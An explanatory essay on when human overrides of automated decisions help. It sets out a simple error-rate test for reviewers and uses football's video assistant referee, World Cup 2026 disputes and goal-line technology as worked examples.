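# Human override in automated decisions: when it reduces disputes and when it brings errors back

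## What is a human override, and how can one tell whether it works?

A human override is a change that a person makes to an automated system's output in a particular case. For example, a radiologist might delete the mark that software put on a brain scan to indicate a bleed, or a benefits officer might lower the fraud score that an algorithm gave a claimant. In machine review, a person decides first and a machine can overrule the decision, as baseball now does with balls and strikes when a player challenges the umpire. Hospitals, courts, employers, insurers and sports leagues use one or the other, mostly hoping to reduce wrong decisions and arguments about them.

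A person who can correct a machine's error can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat the override as one part of human oversight, which they define as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to lower its risks. One of their examples is software that looks for acute haemorrhage in head scans. A radiologist who decides that the output is wrong and changes the report has overridden it. A hospital committee that notices a pattern of such mistakes and restricts the software to certain patients has also intervened, but on the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they warn that overseers miss errors and introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly calls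 human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By either standard, giving a person the power to override a system does little to show that the override works.

### Five choices that describe any design

Five questions are enough to describe any of these arrangements: who decides first, who can trigger a review, which decisions can be reviewed, how wrong the first decision must look before anyone may change it (the intervention threshold), and who has the final say.

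Football has written rules on all five. Its video assistant referee, or VAR, is an official who watches replays in a separate room and advises the referee on the field. The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the Laws of the game, sets out the procedure in its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*. The referee must decide first and cannot give "no decision" and wait for the replay, because IFAB holds that this would lead to indecisive officiating, too many reviews and serious trouble whenever the technology failed. The VAR checks every relevant incident without being asked, but can only recommend a review, which the referee alone can start. Goals, penalties, red cards and mistaken identity are reviewable. IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* added red cards that follow a clearly incorrect second yellow and, if a competition wants it, corner kicks that the referee clearly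 should not have given. The first decision stands unless the replay shows a "clear and obvious error", and the referee has the final say.

In VAR, one person checks another with the help of cameras, so strictly speaking it is neither a human override nor machine review. The same five choices still describe it, so it is easy to compare with the others. The last row of the table describes a generic public office.

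| Arrangement | Decides first | Can trigger a review | Reviewable | Intervention threshold | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video review (football's VAR) | Referee | Referee, usually on the VAR's advice | Listed match-changing decisions | "Clear and obvious error" | Referee |
| Player challenge (cricket) | Umpire | A player, within 15 seconds | Dismissals, such as a catch off the edge of the bat | A glaring error | Television umpire |
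| Full automation (tennis line calling, in its simplest form) | Machine | Nobody | Nothing | None | Machine |
| Caseworker checking a score | Algorithm | Caseworker, or a rule that picks out certain scores | Whatever the office sends to a caseworker | Often unwritten | Caseworker, unless someone appeals |

Zglinski (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and the Video Assistant Referee in Football*, borrows two possible thresholds for overturning a decision from appeal courts. In *de novo* review, the second decision-maker starts from scratch and corrects every mistake. In deferential review, the first decision stands unless it is evidently wrong. IFAB chose deference for all reviewable decisions, but according to Zglinski, leagues across the world have drifted into *de novo* review of factual matters such as offside, and the English Premier League has said so openly. A written threshold also leaves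 plenty of discretion. Baseball's replay officials need "indisputable video evidence" to overturn a call, but somebody still has to judge what is indisputable, as the management scholar Pooya Tabesh (2026) points out in *The World Cup's VAR fights are a preview of every company's AI*. He argues that the subjectivity has moved from what the referee sees to the rules of the review.

### Measured calls and judgement calls

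A measured call depends on a physical fact that a sensor can record, such as whether a ball crossed a line. A judgement call applies a standard on which informed people can differ, such as whether a tackle was reckless. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to act as a reasonable person would. Zglinski places football's Laws on a scale from rules to standards.

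Zglinski argues that video officials can see what the referee missed, but that this doesn't make them better judges of what counts as excessive force. He cites a study of experienced referees in which consensus on whether a challenge was a foul stayed below 63%, and consensus on whether it deserved a yellow or a red card reached only 26%. The video assistant referee is usually a referee too, so reviewing such a call mostly replaces one reasonable opinion with another.

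In *This is not a penalty!*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2020) says he thinks VAR was wrong to settle close offside calls by drawing lines on a still frame, although offside seems the simplest call to measure. A player may not receive a pass while nearer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender. Collins wrote this draft working paper halfway through the Premier League's first season with VAR. He supports Liverpool and discusses his own possible bias in an appendix. He wants to keep replays, but he objects to the measuring for two reasons.

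The first is that the measurement was less precise than it looked. Broadcast cameras ran at 50 frames a second, and the moment of the pass can fall anywhere between two frames. Collins put the possible error at around a foot, which seems high, because a player sprinting at 10 metres a second covers 20 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second. Zglinski cites a calculation of 19 centimetres for one of the league's fastest players, and less for almost everyone else. But even an error of several centimetres is larger than the 2.4-centimetre margin of one offside ruling Collins cites.

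Collins's second objection would apply even if cameras were perfect. In cricket, the ball either touched the bat or it didn't, and the thickness of the edge doesn't matter, so he is content to have microphones help the umpire. Offside is different because the rule exists to stop attackers from gaining an unfair advantage, and that advantage grows with distance. A player who is a millimetre ahead of the defence has gained no real advantage. Collins calls the exact line a false digitisation, and compares it to stamping a tiny clipping of gold with the mark of a full piece. He says officiating should aim at "justice not accuracy". A player should be offside only if he looks offside on a quick replay, with the benefit of the doubt going to the attack, and the referee's decision should stand unless someone can quickly show that it is obviously wrong. He suggests a limit of 20 seconds.

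A statistician whom Collins consulted objected that any yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity has a cut-off, and that judging by eye keeps the cut-off and adds noise. Collins replies that nobody has to enforce a line exactly just because a device can. A driver at 50.1 miles an hour in a 50 zone has broken the limit, but people in many countries would think it outrageous to fine him. Zglinski has a more practical objection. If offside depended on looking offside, people would argue about where the players stood and then about whether the gap was visible enough. He reports that leagues that experimented with removing the calibrated lines got less predictable and less accurate decisions. He would rather keep the rule and draw a thicker line, with an error margin of 10 to 15 centimetres.

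Zglinski's remedy is better because the thicker line allows for measurement error, though someone will always be a millimetre beyond that line. Collins is right only that a sensor cannot determine what kind of call a decision is. Offside is a measured call because the people who write and enforce the Laws treat it as one, and they could do otherwise.

Many decisions have both factual and subjective parts. IFAB classes a player's offside position as factual, and whether that player interfered with an opponent as subjective. In a foul, the point of contact is factual and its intensity is subjective. Under the protocol, the referee can usually rely on the VAR for facts but should use the pitch-side monitor for subjective parts, and should watch at normal speed to assess intensity because slow motion is for facts. Similarly, a caseworker's single power of override may cover both whether a claimant's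 income was under the limit and whether she had a good reason to miss an appointment. The caseworker can correct the first against a payslip, but may have no such record for the second.

### The accuracy test

When the right answer is known, simple arithmetic shows whether an override helps. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *s* the share of machine errors that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer reverses.

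The wrong outputs make up a share *e* of the total. The reviewer repairs some of them and leaves *e*(1 − *s*). The correct outputs make up 1 − *e*, and the reviewer spoils (1 − *e*)*f* of the total. So:

new error rate = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The override helps only if this is smaller than *e*. Taking *e*(1 − *s*) from both sides leaves (1 − *e*)*f* < *es*, or:

*f*/*s* < *e*/(1 − *e*)

The right-hand side is the odds that any given output is wrong. Those odds shrink as the machine improves, so the reviewer has to be correspondingly more careful with correct outputs.

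A reviewer who corrects 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly reverses 4% of its correct outputs can reduce or increase the total number of errors, depending on how often the machine errs. If the machine errs in 20% of 10,000 decisions, it makes 2,000 errors. The reviewer corrects 1,200 of them but wrongly reverses 320 of the 8,000 correct outputs, so errors fall to 1,120. If the machine errs in only 2% of the decisions, it makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 120 of them but wrongly reverses 392 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so errors rise to 472.

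The reviewer did nothing differently. Their break-even point is a machine error rate of 6.25%, which is *f*/(*s* + *f*). Below that rate, the organisation would do better to accept every output. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who still caught 60% of errors would be useful only if they wrongly overrode less than about 1.2% of correct outputs.

A more practical form of the same condition is that repairs must outnumber wrongful overrides. The reviewer made 1,520 changes with the weaker machine, 79% of them right, and 512 with the stronger one, 23% of them right. An organisation that can check its overrides afterwards can therefore tell whether it meets the condition without knowing *e*, *s* or *f*.

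In signal detection theory, *s* is called the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity (how well someone tells errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily they call something an error). Telling reviewers to intervene more often changes their response bias, so it tends to raise both *s* and *f*. A stricter threshold for intervening lowers both. To raise *s* without raising *f*, reviewers need better information or more skill in reading it.

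The test also shows why counting how often people agree with a machine is not enough. Someone who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time, but has an *s* and an *f* of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates measures of how far people follow advice from measures of whether they follow it when they should. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, which correspond to 1 − *s* and *f*. The ratios in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) are similar but cover only cases in which the person and the machine first disagreed and one of them was right, so they leave out the machine errors that the person would have made too.

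The test's most serious limit is that it needs a known right answer. For a line call, a good camera can supply one that is close enough. But when experienced referees disagree about a foul, *s* and *f* have no agreed value, and we can measure only agreement with some panel.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the haemorrhage example, a missed bleed may kill, while a false alarm may lead to another scan. With the 2% machine, the reviewer removes 120 errors and adds 392, so the override would still reduce total harm if the average removed error were more than about 3.3 times as harmful as the average added one. That could easily be true in a hospital, but anyone who relies on that ratio has to justify it.

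The values of *s* and *f* can also drift. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. If attention fades when errors are rare, a reviewer who caught 60% of a bad machine's errors will probably catch a smaller share of a good machine's, and the 2% example overstates the reviewer's performance.

### Disputes, reversals, accuracy and trust

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The dispute rate is the share that somebody formally challenges, appeals or protests. The overturn rate is the share of those challenges that succeed. Trust is what people believe about the process and whether they will accept its results, which researchers usually have to measure by asking them. Organisations often offer one of these as evidence of another.

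Errors and disputes are separate. IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* state that some decisions "will inevitably be wrong or cause debate and discussion", and add that some people enjoy the discussion. A dispute rate also depends on how easy it is to complain, so a fully automated system with no right of challenge has a dispute rate of zero, whatever its error rate.

People may trust a system more or less than its accuracy warrants. Collins observes that ball-tracking ended arguments with tennis umpires, although he could get figures only for its average errors, not its largest ones. Tabesh describes the opposite case, in which fans who see officials measure offside to the centimetre may come to expect the same certainty about penalties, and trust the whole process less when they do not get it. According to Zglinski, VAR almost eliminated clear offside errors, but complaints about penalties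 stayed at least as loud as before.

The overturn rate is the easiest of the four to misread. Zglinski reports that in the German Bundesliga's 2017/18 season, VARs advised referees to review 50 decisions and the referees changed 48 of them, or 96%. The rate was 82% at the 2018 World Cup and 68% in Portugal's top league. The VARs had picked those 50 German decisions out of a whole season because they looked wrong, so the 96% doesn't measure how often referees err overall. A reversal also doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, since Zglinski finds that referees struggle to decide against a VAR who has just told them, in front of a full stadium, that they may have made a mistake.

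The same selection happens wherever people choose what to challenge. Suppose umpires make 10,000 calls and get 200 wrong, and suppose every reversal is correct. Players who challenge only when they feel sure might bring 50 challenges and win 40, an overturn rate of 80%. Players who face no penalty for a failed challenge might bring 400 and win 120, a rate of 30%. The umpires were equally accurate both times, but the arrangement with the lower overturn rate corrected three times as many errors. The overturn rate also doesn't measure how many wrong calls went unchallenged. To find that out, someone has to re-check a random sample of all the decisions, including those nobody challenged.

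## Why did video review in football create new disputes?

The Premier League's clubs voted unanimously in November 2018 to adopt VAR, and they have used it since the 2019/20 season. By July 2026, some fans were saying that it was ruining the World Cup (Garsd 2026, *At the World Cup, has 'VAR' gone too far?*), though the article isn't a survey and doesn't show how many fans agree. Some of the current complaints could not have existed before VAR. People now argue about whether the VAR should have stepped in, how far back in the match the VAR could look, and whether the rules allowed a review at all. These arguments come from steps in the protocol that require someone to use discretion.

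### From silent check to final decision

The VAR hears everything the match officials say but has to press a button to speak to the referee. A VAR who checks an incident and finds no clear and obvious error usually says nothing, which IFAB calls a "silent check". Spectators therefore learn very little from most checks. When a penalty appeal fails, they can't tell whether the VAR agreed with the referee or thought the decision was wrong but not clearly and obviously wrong.

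The VAR also has to decide whether an incident falls into a reviewable category, which can be difficult. After a goal, for example, the VAR may review the attacking phase that "led directly" to it, including how the attacking team won the ball, but IFAB sets no limit in time or distance on how far back that phase can start.

The threshold for intervention is another source of dispute. Under IFAB's *VARs Experiment Protocol (Summary)*, written for the trials, the VAR asks "was the decision clearly wrong?" rather than "was the decision correct?" IFAB wanted the referee to remain the key official. But VARs differ in what they consider clearly wrong. *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?* (Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, 2024) found that younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs in Dutch football recommended significantly more reviews. The standard can also change between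 matches. Pierluigi Collina, head of referees at FIFA, football's world governing body, holds that a VAR should adjust to how much contact the referee has been allowing, according to *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing* (Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci, 2026).

Even if every VAR applied the threshold in the same way, the threshold would allow opposite calls to stand. Suppose half of all experienced referees would give a penalty for a certain tackle. The VAR would then leave the referee's decision alone, whether the referee gave the penalty or waved play on. Two teams could therefore suffer the same tackle and get different results, with both VARs following the protocol. This is a consequence of deferring to the referee, but it looks like inconsistency to a supporter watching both replays.

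The referee decides whether to accept the VAR's recommendation, and normally uses the pitchside monitor only for subjective decisions. But IFAB also lets referees use the monitor for a factual decision when this would help "sell" it, for instance late in a close match, so a trip to the monitor doesn't always mean the referee is in doubt.

The VAR chooses which angle and speed to show first, though the referee can ask for others. Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou of Western University cite a study in which 88 elite referees from five countries gave harsher punishments after watching incidents in slow motion. IFAB's rule that intensity be judged at normal speed guards against this, but officials still have to decide which parts of an incident concern intensity and which concern fact.

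The review has no time limit because IFAB puts accuracy before speed. But UEFA, which runs European football, told referees in July 2026 that a long review is often a sign that the original decision wasn't clearly wrong, according to an Associated Press report carried by WHIO.

The referee may announce and explain the final decision to the crowd if the competition allows. However, *Effects of the Video Assistant Referee on Games in the Bundesliga* (2024) concludes that VAR has only a limited ability to counteract the referee's own biases. Under the protocol, a match also normally remains valid even if the VAR was wrong or reviewed something that wasn't reviewable.

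### What the 98.3% figure measures

*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2020), the most widely quoted evidence for VAR, analysed 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks, with a median length of 22 seconds. Of the 795 reviews, the 534 that used the pitchside monitor took a median of 62 seconds, and the 261 that didn't took a median of 15 seconds. Referees' decisions were correct 92.1% of the time initially and 98.3% of the time after VAR intervention.

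If both percentages apply to all 9,732 checks, referees originally got about 770 decisions wrong, and about 165 were still wrong after the checks. VAR therefore removed a net total of roughly 600 errors, or one every three or four matches, from decisions that can settle a match.

That result covers only potentially match-changing incidents, although Schneider and Zhou summarise it as referees getting "calls right" 92.1% of the time. VARs made between four and five checks per match. The Bundesliga study cites an estimate that a referee makes around 137 visible decisions in a match, so VARs checked roughly 3% of them. The protocol did not cover midfield free kicks, throw-ins or, at that time, second yellow cards.

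For judgement calls, the 98.3% figure can only show agreement with whoever assessed the footage, so it is not a measurement in the sense that a line call is. An assessor trained to think like a VAR may well agree with the VAR more often than another referee would. IFAB, which designed the protocol, also cooperated in the research and helped to pay for it. None of this means the improvement isn't real, particularly for plain mistakes that anyone can see on a replay.

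The two percentages also show only the net effect. If errors fell by 600, VARs could have corrected 600 and introduced none, or corrected 680 and introduced 80. And a supporter who thinks a VAR should not have intervened may be angry about a decision that is among the 98.3% counted as correct.

### Errors that the threshold leaves in place

The Premier League's Key Match Incidents Panel, which started work in the 2022/23 season, addresses these questions more directly because it votes on the referee and the VAR separately. Three of its five members are former players or coaches, one represents the league and one comes from the referees' organisation, according to Sports Illustrated's *2026–27 Premier League Table Without VAR Errors*. The members first decide whether the referee's call was right under the Laws and the league's usual interpretation. They then decide whether the VAR responded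 correctly, given the available replays, what the referee said at the time, and the high bar for intervening.

The panel found 25 VAR errors in 2025/26, up from 18 the season before, according to BBC Sport figures republished by Adom Online. Three were wrong interventions, and in the other 22 cases the VAR should have intervened but didn't. BBC Sport (2026) counted 13 errors in the first half of 2025/26, more than the 10 at the same stage of the previous season but fewer than the 20 and 23 in the two seasons before that.

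Figures from March 2026, in Goal's *Four more Premier League referee errors identified*, make it possible to estimate how much VAR was correcting. VARs had intervened 83 times that season, and the panel thought that three of the interventions were wrong. It counted 54 remaining mistakes altogether, including 18 by VARs. The other 36 were referees' errors that fell below the threshold or outside the protocol. Assume that the other 80 interventions each corrected a wrong call. Then referees had made 131 wrong calls:

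| What happened to the wrong call | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VAR intervened and corrected it | 80 | 61% |
| VAR should have intervened but didn't | 15 | 11% |
| VAR was right not to intervene, or couldn't | 36 | 27% |

By the panel's standards, VAR clearly made decisions more accurate. It corrected 80 errors and wrongly changed only three decisions. But the protocol's limits left 36 errors that better VARs could not have corrected, twice as many as VARs' own mistakes left.

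In the tenth round of the 2026/27 season, the panel found six uncorrected refereeing errors, equalling its record for one weekend, but blamed the VAR for only two of them. Gulf News' *Premier League refereeing errors reach joint-record high after controversial decisions* reported that the panel voted 5–0 that Crystal Palace should not have been given a late penalty against Liverpool, but also decided that the VAR was right not to intervene. Three of the five members thought Everton's Thierno Barry had handled the ball before scoring against Coventry, but all five agreed that the VAR was right to let the goal stand because the replays weren't conclusive.

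A Liverpool supporter might understandably find this maddening. Before VAR, the league could have told the club that the referee had made a mistake in real time. Now the league's explanation is that everyone on the panel thinks the call was wrong, but that the official watching the replays was correct to leave it alone. That position is coherent if VAR is meant to remove only obvious errors, but it is little comfort to someone who thought VAR was meant to get decisions right.

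Panel members also disagree about the threshold for a review. When West Ham lost at Brentford in May 2026, they voted 3–2 that West Ham should have had a penalty but 4–1 that the VAR should not have recommended a review, according to Sportal.bg's *Признаха за важна грешка в полза на Манчестър Сити*. Figures for two seasons may therefore differ partly because panellists applied the threshold differently. The totals also depend on who counts. Early in 2026/27, Sports Illustrated reported five VAR errors, while a BBC report on Head Topics, *Premier League KMI Panel logs joint-record six on-field errors in one weekend*, gave six.

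In England the panel's votes help determine referees' bonuses. Scotland's league scrapped a similar panel in the summer of 2026 because clubs were frustrated with how its members voted on video review decisions.

### Egypt's disallowed goal

Egypt were leading Argentina, the world champions, 1–0 in the round of 16 at the 2026 World Cup when Mostafa Zico made it 2–0 in the 58th minute. The VAR recommended a review because Egypt's Marwan Attia had stepped on Lisandro Martínez's foot earlier in the move, at the other end of the pitch. The referee watched the replay and cancelled the goal. Egypt later scored another goal, but Argentina came back to win 3–2.

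Sources disagree about how long before the goal the foul happened. Schneider and Zhou give both "nearly a minute" and 17 seconds in the same article, and put the distance at more than 80 metres. Seventeen seconds is much more plausible, since covering 80 metres in a minute is walking pace. At 17 seconds, the attack moved upfield at just under 5 metres a second, which is reasonable for what Fox Sports' *Egypt Goal vs. Argentina Controversially Disallowed After VAR Check* called a breakaway.

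The argument was mostly about whether the VAR could go back that far. Al-Monitor (2026) reported the view that the foul was outside the reviewable phase, since Argentina were attacking when it happened and play then changed direction. Former Premier League referees Chris Foy and Mark Clattenburg disagreed. Foy thought it was one continuous move because the ball kept travelling forward, while Clattenburg thought the time and distance had broken the connection. *What to know about new rules and technology* (Robson, 2026) reported Collina's response that there was "no defined limit" on either.

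Collina is right about the text, because IFAB expressly allows a review of how the attacking team gained possession. The fact that Argentina had the ball just before doesn't rule one out. If Attia's foul helped Egypt to win the ball, it is hard to argue that the VAR went beyond the protocol. Clattenburg objects to how much the protocol leaves open. "Led directly" may or may not cover 17 seconds and 80 metres, and the referee can't settle that by watching a replay.

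Egypt's football federation also complained about consistency. Late in the match, Mohamed Salah went down after contact with Julián Álvarez, but the referee did not review it because he and the VAR both considered the contact normal. The analyst Ali El Garni accepted that Attia had committed a foul, but doubted that officials would have cancelled an Argentine goal in the same circumstances, according to Aaj News' *VAR controversy engulfs Argentina's win over Egypt at World Cup*. There is little evidence either way. In the group stage, the VAR had checked a possible foul by Argentina's Alexis Mac Allister before a Lionel Messi goal against Austria and found none, as a former VAR explained for ESPN. The different outcomes could reflect bias or two correct decisions about different challenges, and it is difficult for anyone outside the video room to tell which because the checks are silent.

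Schneider and Zhou propose that a review should stop at the point where possession, positions and the chance to challenge for the ball have "genuinely reset". Officials would still have to judge when that was. They also suggest, more usefully, that after an important review FIFA should publish the time and distance involved, the threshold the officials applied, and whether the officials thought play had reset. This would at least let people compare one match with another.

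### Norway's disallowed goal

Norway's quarter-final against England was 1–1 when Torbjørn Heggem scored from a rebound after a corner. Replays showed that Erling Haaland had pushed England's Elliot Anderson to the ground before the corner taker kicked the ball. The referee disallowed the goal and ordered Norway to take the corner again. Norway lost 2–1 after extra time.

Here the authority for the review was clear but very new. IFAB (2026) had announced it on 31 May, less than two weeks before the tournament. At this World Cup, a VAR could recommend a monitor review if the attacking team committed a clear offence before a corner or free kick and the offence directly affected a goal, a penalty or a card. The referee would then order a retake.

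A Premier League match between Everton and Manchester City earlier that month was an example of the trouble such cases cause. At an Everton corner, City's Bernardo Silva held Merlin Röhl. The VAR thought he couldn't intervene because the holding had started before the kick. The panel disagreed 5–0, since the holding had continued once the ball was in play. Everton did not get a penalty, and the match finished 3–3. The World Cup rule wouldn't have helped them, because it covers only offences by the attacking team, and Silva was defending.

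That one-sidedness also matters in the Norway case. Haaland and Anderson had been jostling each other before the push, and Schneider and Zhou point out that the review didn't appear to include Anderson's part in the jostling. They don't claim that Anderson provoked the push or that the decision was wrong. Still, the officials had to choose when the incident started, and the new rule directed them to look for what an attacker had done.

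### Embolo's red card

Argentina and Switzerland were level at 1–1 in the 72nd minute of another quarter-final when the Swiss forward Breel Embolo fell under a challenge from Leandro Paredes. The referee, João Pinheiro, showed Paredes a yellow card. The VAR advised him that Paredes hadn't committed a foul. Pinheiro watched the replay, cancelled the card and booked Embolo for simulation (pretending to be fouled). It was Embolo's second yellow card, so he had to leave the field. Argentina won 3–1 after extra time.

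A VAR can't normally review a first yellow card such as the one Paredes received. The officials reviewed it under the provision on mistaken identity, which is meant for cases where the referee punishes the wrong person. The Independent's *VAR will punish more divers at the World Cup* gives the example of a 2014 Premier League match in which the referee sent off Arsenal's Kieran Gibbs for an offence by his team-mate Alex Oxlade-Chamberlain. Until 2026, the provision covered only mix-ups between team-mates. IFAB then extended it to players of either team.

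Embolo's case is a poor fit even for the wider version. Pinheiro knew who Paredes was and booked him for a foul he thought he had seen, but on review he decided that there hadn't been one. Simulation is a separate offence, so nobody else had committed that foul.

But official descriptions of the new power were loose. FIFA's *The IFAB introduces further measures to improve match flow and player behaviour* (2026) described it as applying when the referee "penalises the wrong team". In its explanatory note, IFAB wrote that the offence itself could not be reviewed "except in the context of mistaken identity", which a VAR could easily read as permission to review the offence in those cases. There was also a precedent from the same tournament, in the match between the USA and Paraguay, where officials had cancelled Tim Ream's yellow card and booked Miguel Almirón for simulation. The Independent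 could find no earlier use of the provision for this purpose, and understood that FIFA was happy with this use.

IFAB returned to the matter on 27 July, stating in *Circular no. 34* (2026) that a VAR can review a first yellow card only to identify who committed the offence that the referee penalised, and that "the offence itself cannot be reviewed/changed". IFAB added that the use of the clause against simulation at the World Cup "was well received", and that it would consider this use in its coming review of the whole protocol. Officials may not use the clause this way until that review ends.

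The Associated Press reported that the circular "confirmed" that Embolo should not have been sent off. FIFA told reporters that it saw no "refereeing or VAR error" and that the decision had "restored justice", according to beIN Sports' *FIFA defends VAR decisions at the 2026 World Cup* (2026).

Neither statement quite matches the circular. IFAB didn't mention Embolo in it or describe any decision as wrong. It also made its clarifications effective for competitions starting on or after 1 July, and the World Cup had started in June. But a clarification is supposed to explain what a rule already means. If the clause never allowed a review of the offence, the VAR had no authority to reopen Paredes's yellow card, and without that review Embolo would have stayed on the pitch. The AP's conclusion is a sensible inference from the circular, though IFAB didn't state it there.

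FIFA's defence mostly doesn't address whether the VAR was entitled to raise the incident. Embolo may well have dived, and a yellow card may have been the right punishment, but neither would establish that the review was allowed. FIFA also described the booking of Paredes as a factual error, although deciding whether a player has dived or simply fallen is often a judgement call. Most plausibly, the officials reached a defensible view of the incident through a review that the protocol didn't permit. IFAB seems to have liked the result but not the method, which would explain why it praised and banned the practice in the same paragraph.

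### Has the argument moved?

These cases suggest that video review moves disagreement from the referee's call to the VAR's decision to intervene. El Garni accepted the foul on Martínez but objected to how far back the VAR had looked. In the Embolo case, FIFA, IFAB and the press argued mainly about what a VAR could review. Premier League panellists can agree unanimously that a penalty was wrong and still need a separate vote about the VAR.

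But many of the disputes were of a kind that people had long before VAR. Germany had an extra-time goal against Paraguay disallowed because Waldemar Anton had pushed the goalkeeper, and critics said there had been hardly any contact. Egypt's complaint about Salah was an ordinary penalty dispute. In the tenth round of the Premier League season, two of the five panellists would have sent off Leeds United's Jayden Bogle for a tackle that the majority didn't consider serious foul play.

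So it is more accurate to say that VAR added a second argument and, for judgement calls, did not end the first. The second is also harder to settle with better cameras. A sharper picture might end any doubt about whether Attia stepped on Martínez's foot, but it won't show whether the attack started there. These three cases can't show whether the total amount of disagreement has risen, because reporters covered them for being among the World Cup's most contentious decisions.

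The same selection hides VAR's successes. When a VAR corrects a plain mistake, most people accept it and soon stop discussing it. In the round that produced the six Premier League errors, a VAR intervention also led to a correct red card for Brentford's Igor Thiago, which got much less attention and doesn't appear in the error count. Most of the roughly 80 corrections in the 2025/26 figures are of this kind. During the 2018 World Cup, The Economist's *VAR increases refereeing accuracy, but not the total penalty count* reported IFAB's estimate that 1.1% of decisions were wrong with VAR and 7% without it. IFAB had an interest in a favorable estimate, but the later evidence also suggests that VAR reduces errors.

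This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish VAR because it causes arguments. Without VAR, the 80 teams wronged by those decisions would have had a stronger complaint than most people who complain now. It is a weaker reply to those who dispute the threshold or scope of review, since they usually want VAR to work differently.

Referees don't necessarily get credit for the corrections, either. *How Soccer’s Video Assistant Referee (VAR) Influences Belief in Human Referees’ Competence*, published in Behavioral Scientist, describes an experiment in which people watched a referee's decisions and then rated him. When the incident was ambiguous, they rated him lower if he overturned his first call, even if the new call was right.

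### Wider powers from 2026/27

Some of the worst injustices under VAR were mistakes it wasn't allowed to correct. In February 2026, an Inter Milan player exaggerated slight contact from a Juventus opponent, who received a second yellow card and was sent off. The VAR could see the mistake but had no power to intervene. Leeds United's Gabriel Gudmundsson suffered a similar error against Crystal Palace the same season.

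In *Circular no. 32* (2026), issued in March, IFAB made clearly incorrect second yellow cards reviewable, alongside the changes on mistaken identity and corner kicks. It also announced a review of the whole protocol, ten years after its introduction. In Circular 34, IFAB then offered other competitions a trial of the rule under which Norway had lost their goal.

The change to second yellows would have helped Juventus and Gudmundsson and is hard to object to, but it has already created a new boundary. A VAR can now remove a second yellow that the referee clearly shouldn't have shown, but can't recommend one that the referee forgot. In the same tenth round, the panel thought Bournemouth's Marcus Tavernier should have received a second yellow for delaying a restart, but UA.News' *Six refereeing errors recorded in English Premier League round* noted that the VAR couldn't intervene. The restriction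 also makes the Embolo case look stranger, since a clause about identity had led to the kind of second yellow that a VAR isn't supposed to prompt.

IFAB could close this gap by letting VARs recommend missing second yellows as well. They would then have to check every foul by a player who already had a yellow card, most of which are judgement calls, and there would be many more reviews. UEFA, however, wants VARs to do less. Before the 2026/27 season, it told the referees' chiefs of its 55 member federations that VAR "is not meant to re-referee the game", and asked for shorter reviews and fewer interventions. The two policies are compatible in principle, because IFAB has widened the list of reviewable decisions and UEFA wants a stricter threshold for intervening in them, but VARs in UEFA's competitions now have to check more decisions while intervening less often.

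## Do disputes end when a machine measures the answer?

Most arguments about VAR concern fouls, dives and the scope of a review, which no sensor can settle. Calls that a machine can measure should cause fewer disputes, and goal-line technology has almost ended arguments about whether the ball crossed the line. Electronic line calling in tennis and semi-automated offside in football have been less successful, even though they also use cameras to track a ball or a body precisely. The three systems differ mainly in how much people have to do between the measurement and the decision.

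| System | What the machine reports | What people still do | Stated error or tolerance | What a player can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-line technology | Whether the whole ball crossed the line | The referee acts on the signal | Up to 3 cm in FIFA's first standard; makers claim a few millimetres | Nothing, though a VAR can check |
| Electronic line calling | Every "out" and "fault" | Operators run it, and the umpire makes the call if it fails | An average of 3.6 mm in Hawk-Eye's older figures | Nothing about where the ball landed |
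| Semi-automated offside | A proposed onside or offside position | The VAR confirms the moment of the kick, and officials judge interference | 5 cm in the attacker's favour in the Premier League | Nothing, though the VAR checks every goal |

### Goal-line technology

A goal counts only if the whole ball has crossed the whole line. To check this, the Premier League has used a system made by Hawk-Eye, a British ball-tracking company, since 2013. Seven cameras around each goal track the ball, software calculates its position, and the referee's watch vibrates within a second if it is a goal. Nobody has to choose a frame or confirm the result. The referee formally has the final say but has little reason to overrule the system.

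When FIFA first licensed goal-line systems, it accepted errors of up to 3 centimetres, while Hawk-Eye claimed to be accurate to a few millimetres. The difference mattered in January 2019, when Manchester City's John Stones cleared the ball when little more than a centimetre of it had still to cross the line. City beat Liverpool 2–1 and later won the league by one point. An error of the size FIFA allowed could have reversed the call, yet hardly anyone disputed it. People seem to have trusted Hawk-Eye's figure or the picture on the screen.

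The best-known failure came on 17 June 2020, in the Premier League's first match after the pandemic break. Aston Villa's goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, caught a Sheffield United free kick and stumbled backwards, carrying the ball well over his own line. Referee Michael Oliver's watch didn't signal a goal, so he let play continue, and the match finished 0–0. Hawk-Eye apologised and said the goalkeeper, a defender and the post had blocked the view of all seven cameras, which had never happened before in more than 9,000 matches.

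The VAR could have corrected the mistake, because the protocol allows a check of any possible goal and television replays showed the ball over the line. The referees' organisation said he hadn't intervened because the officials on the field had received no signal and the situation was unique. But the watch also gives no signal when the ball hasn't crossed the line. The officials couldn't tell whether there was no goal or the cameras couldn't see the ball, and they assumed there was no goal.

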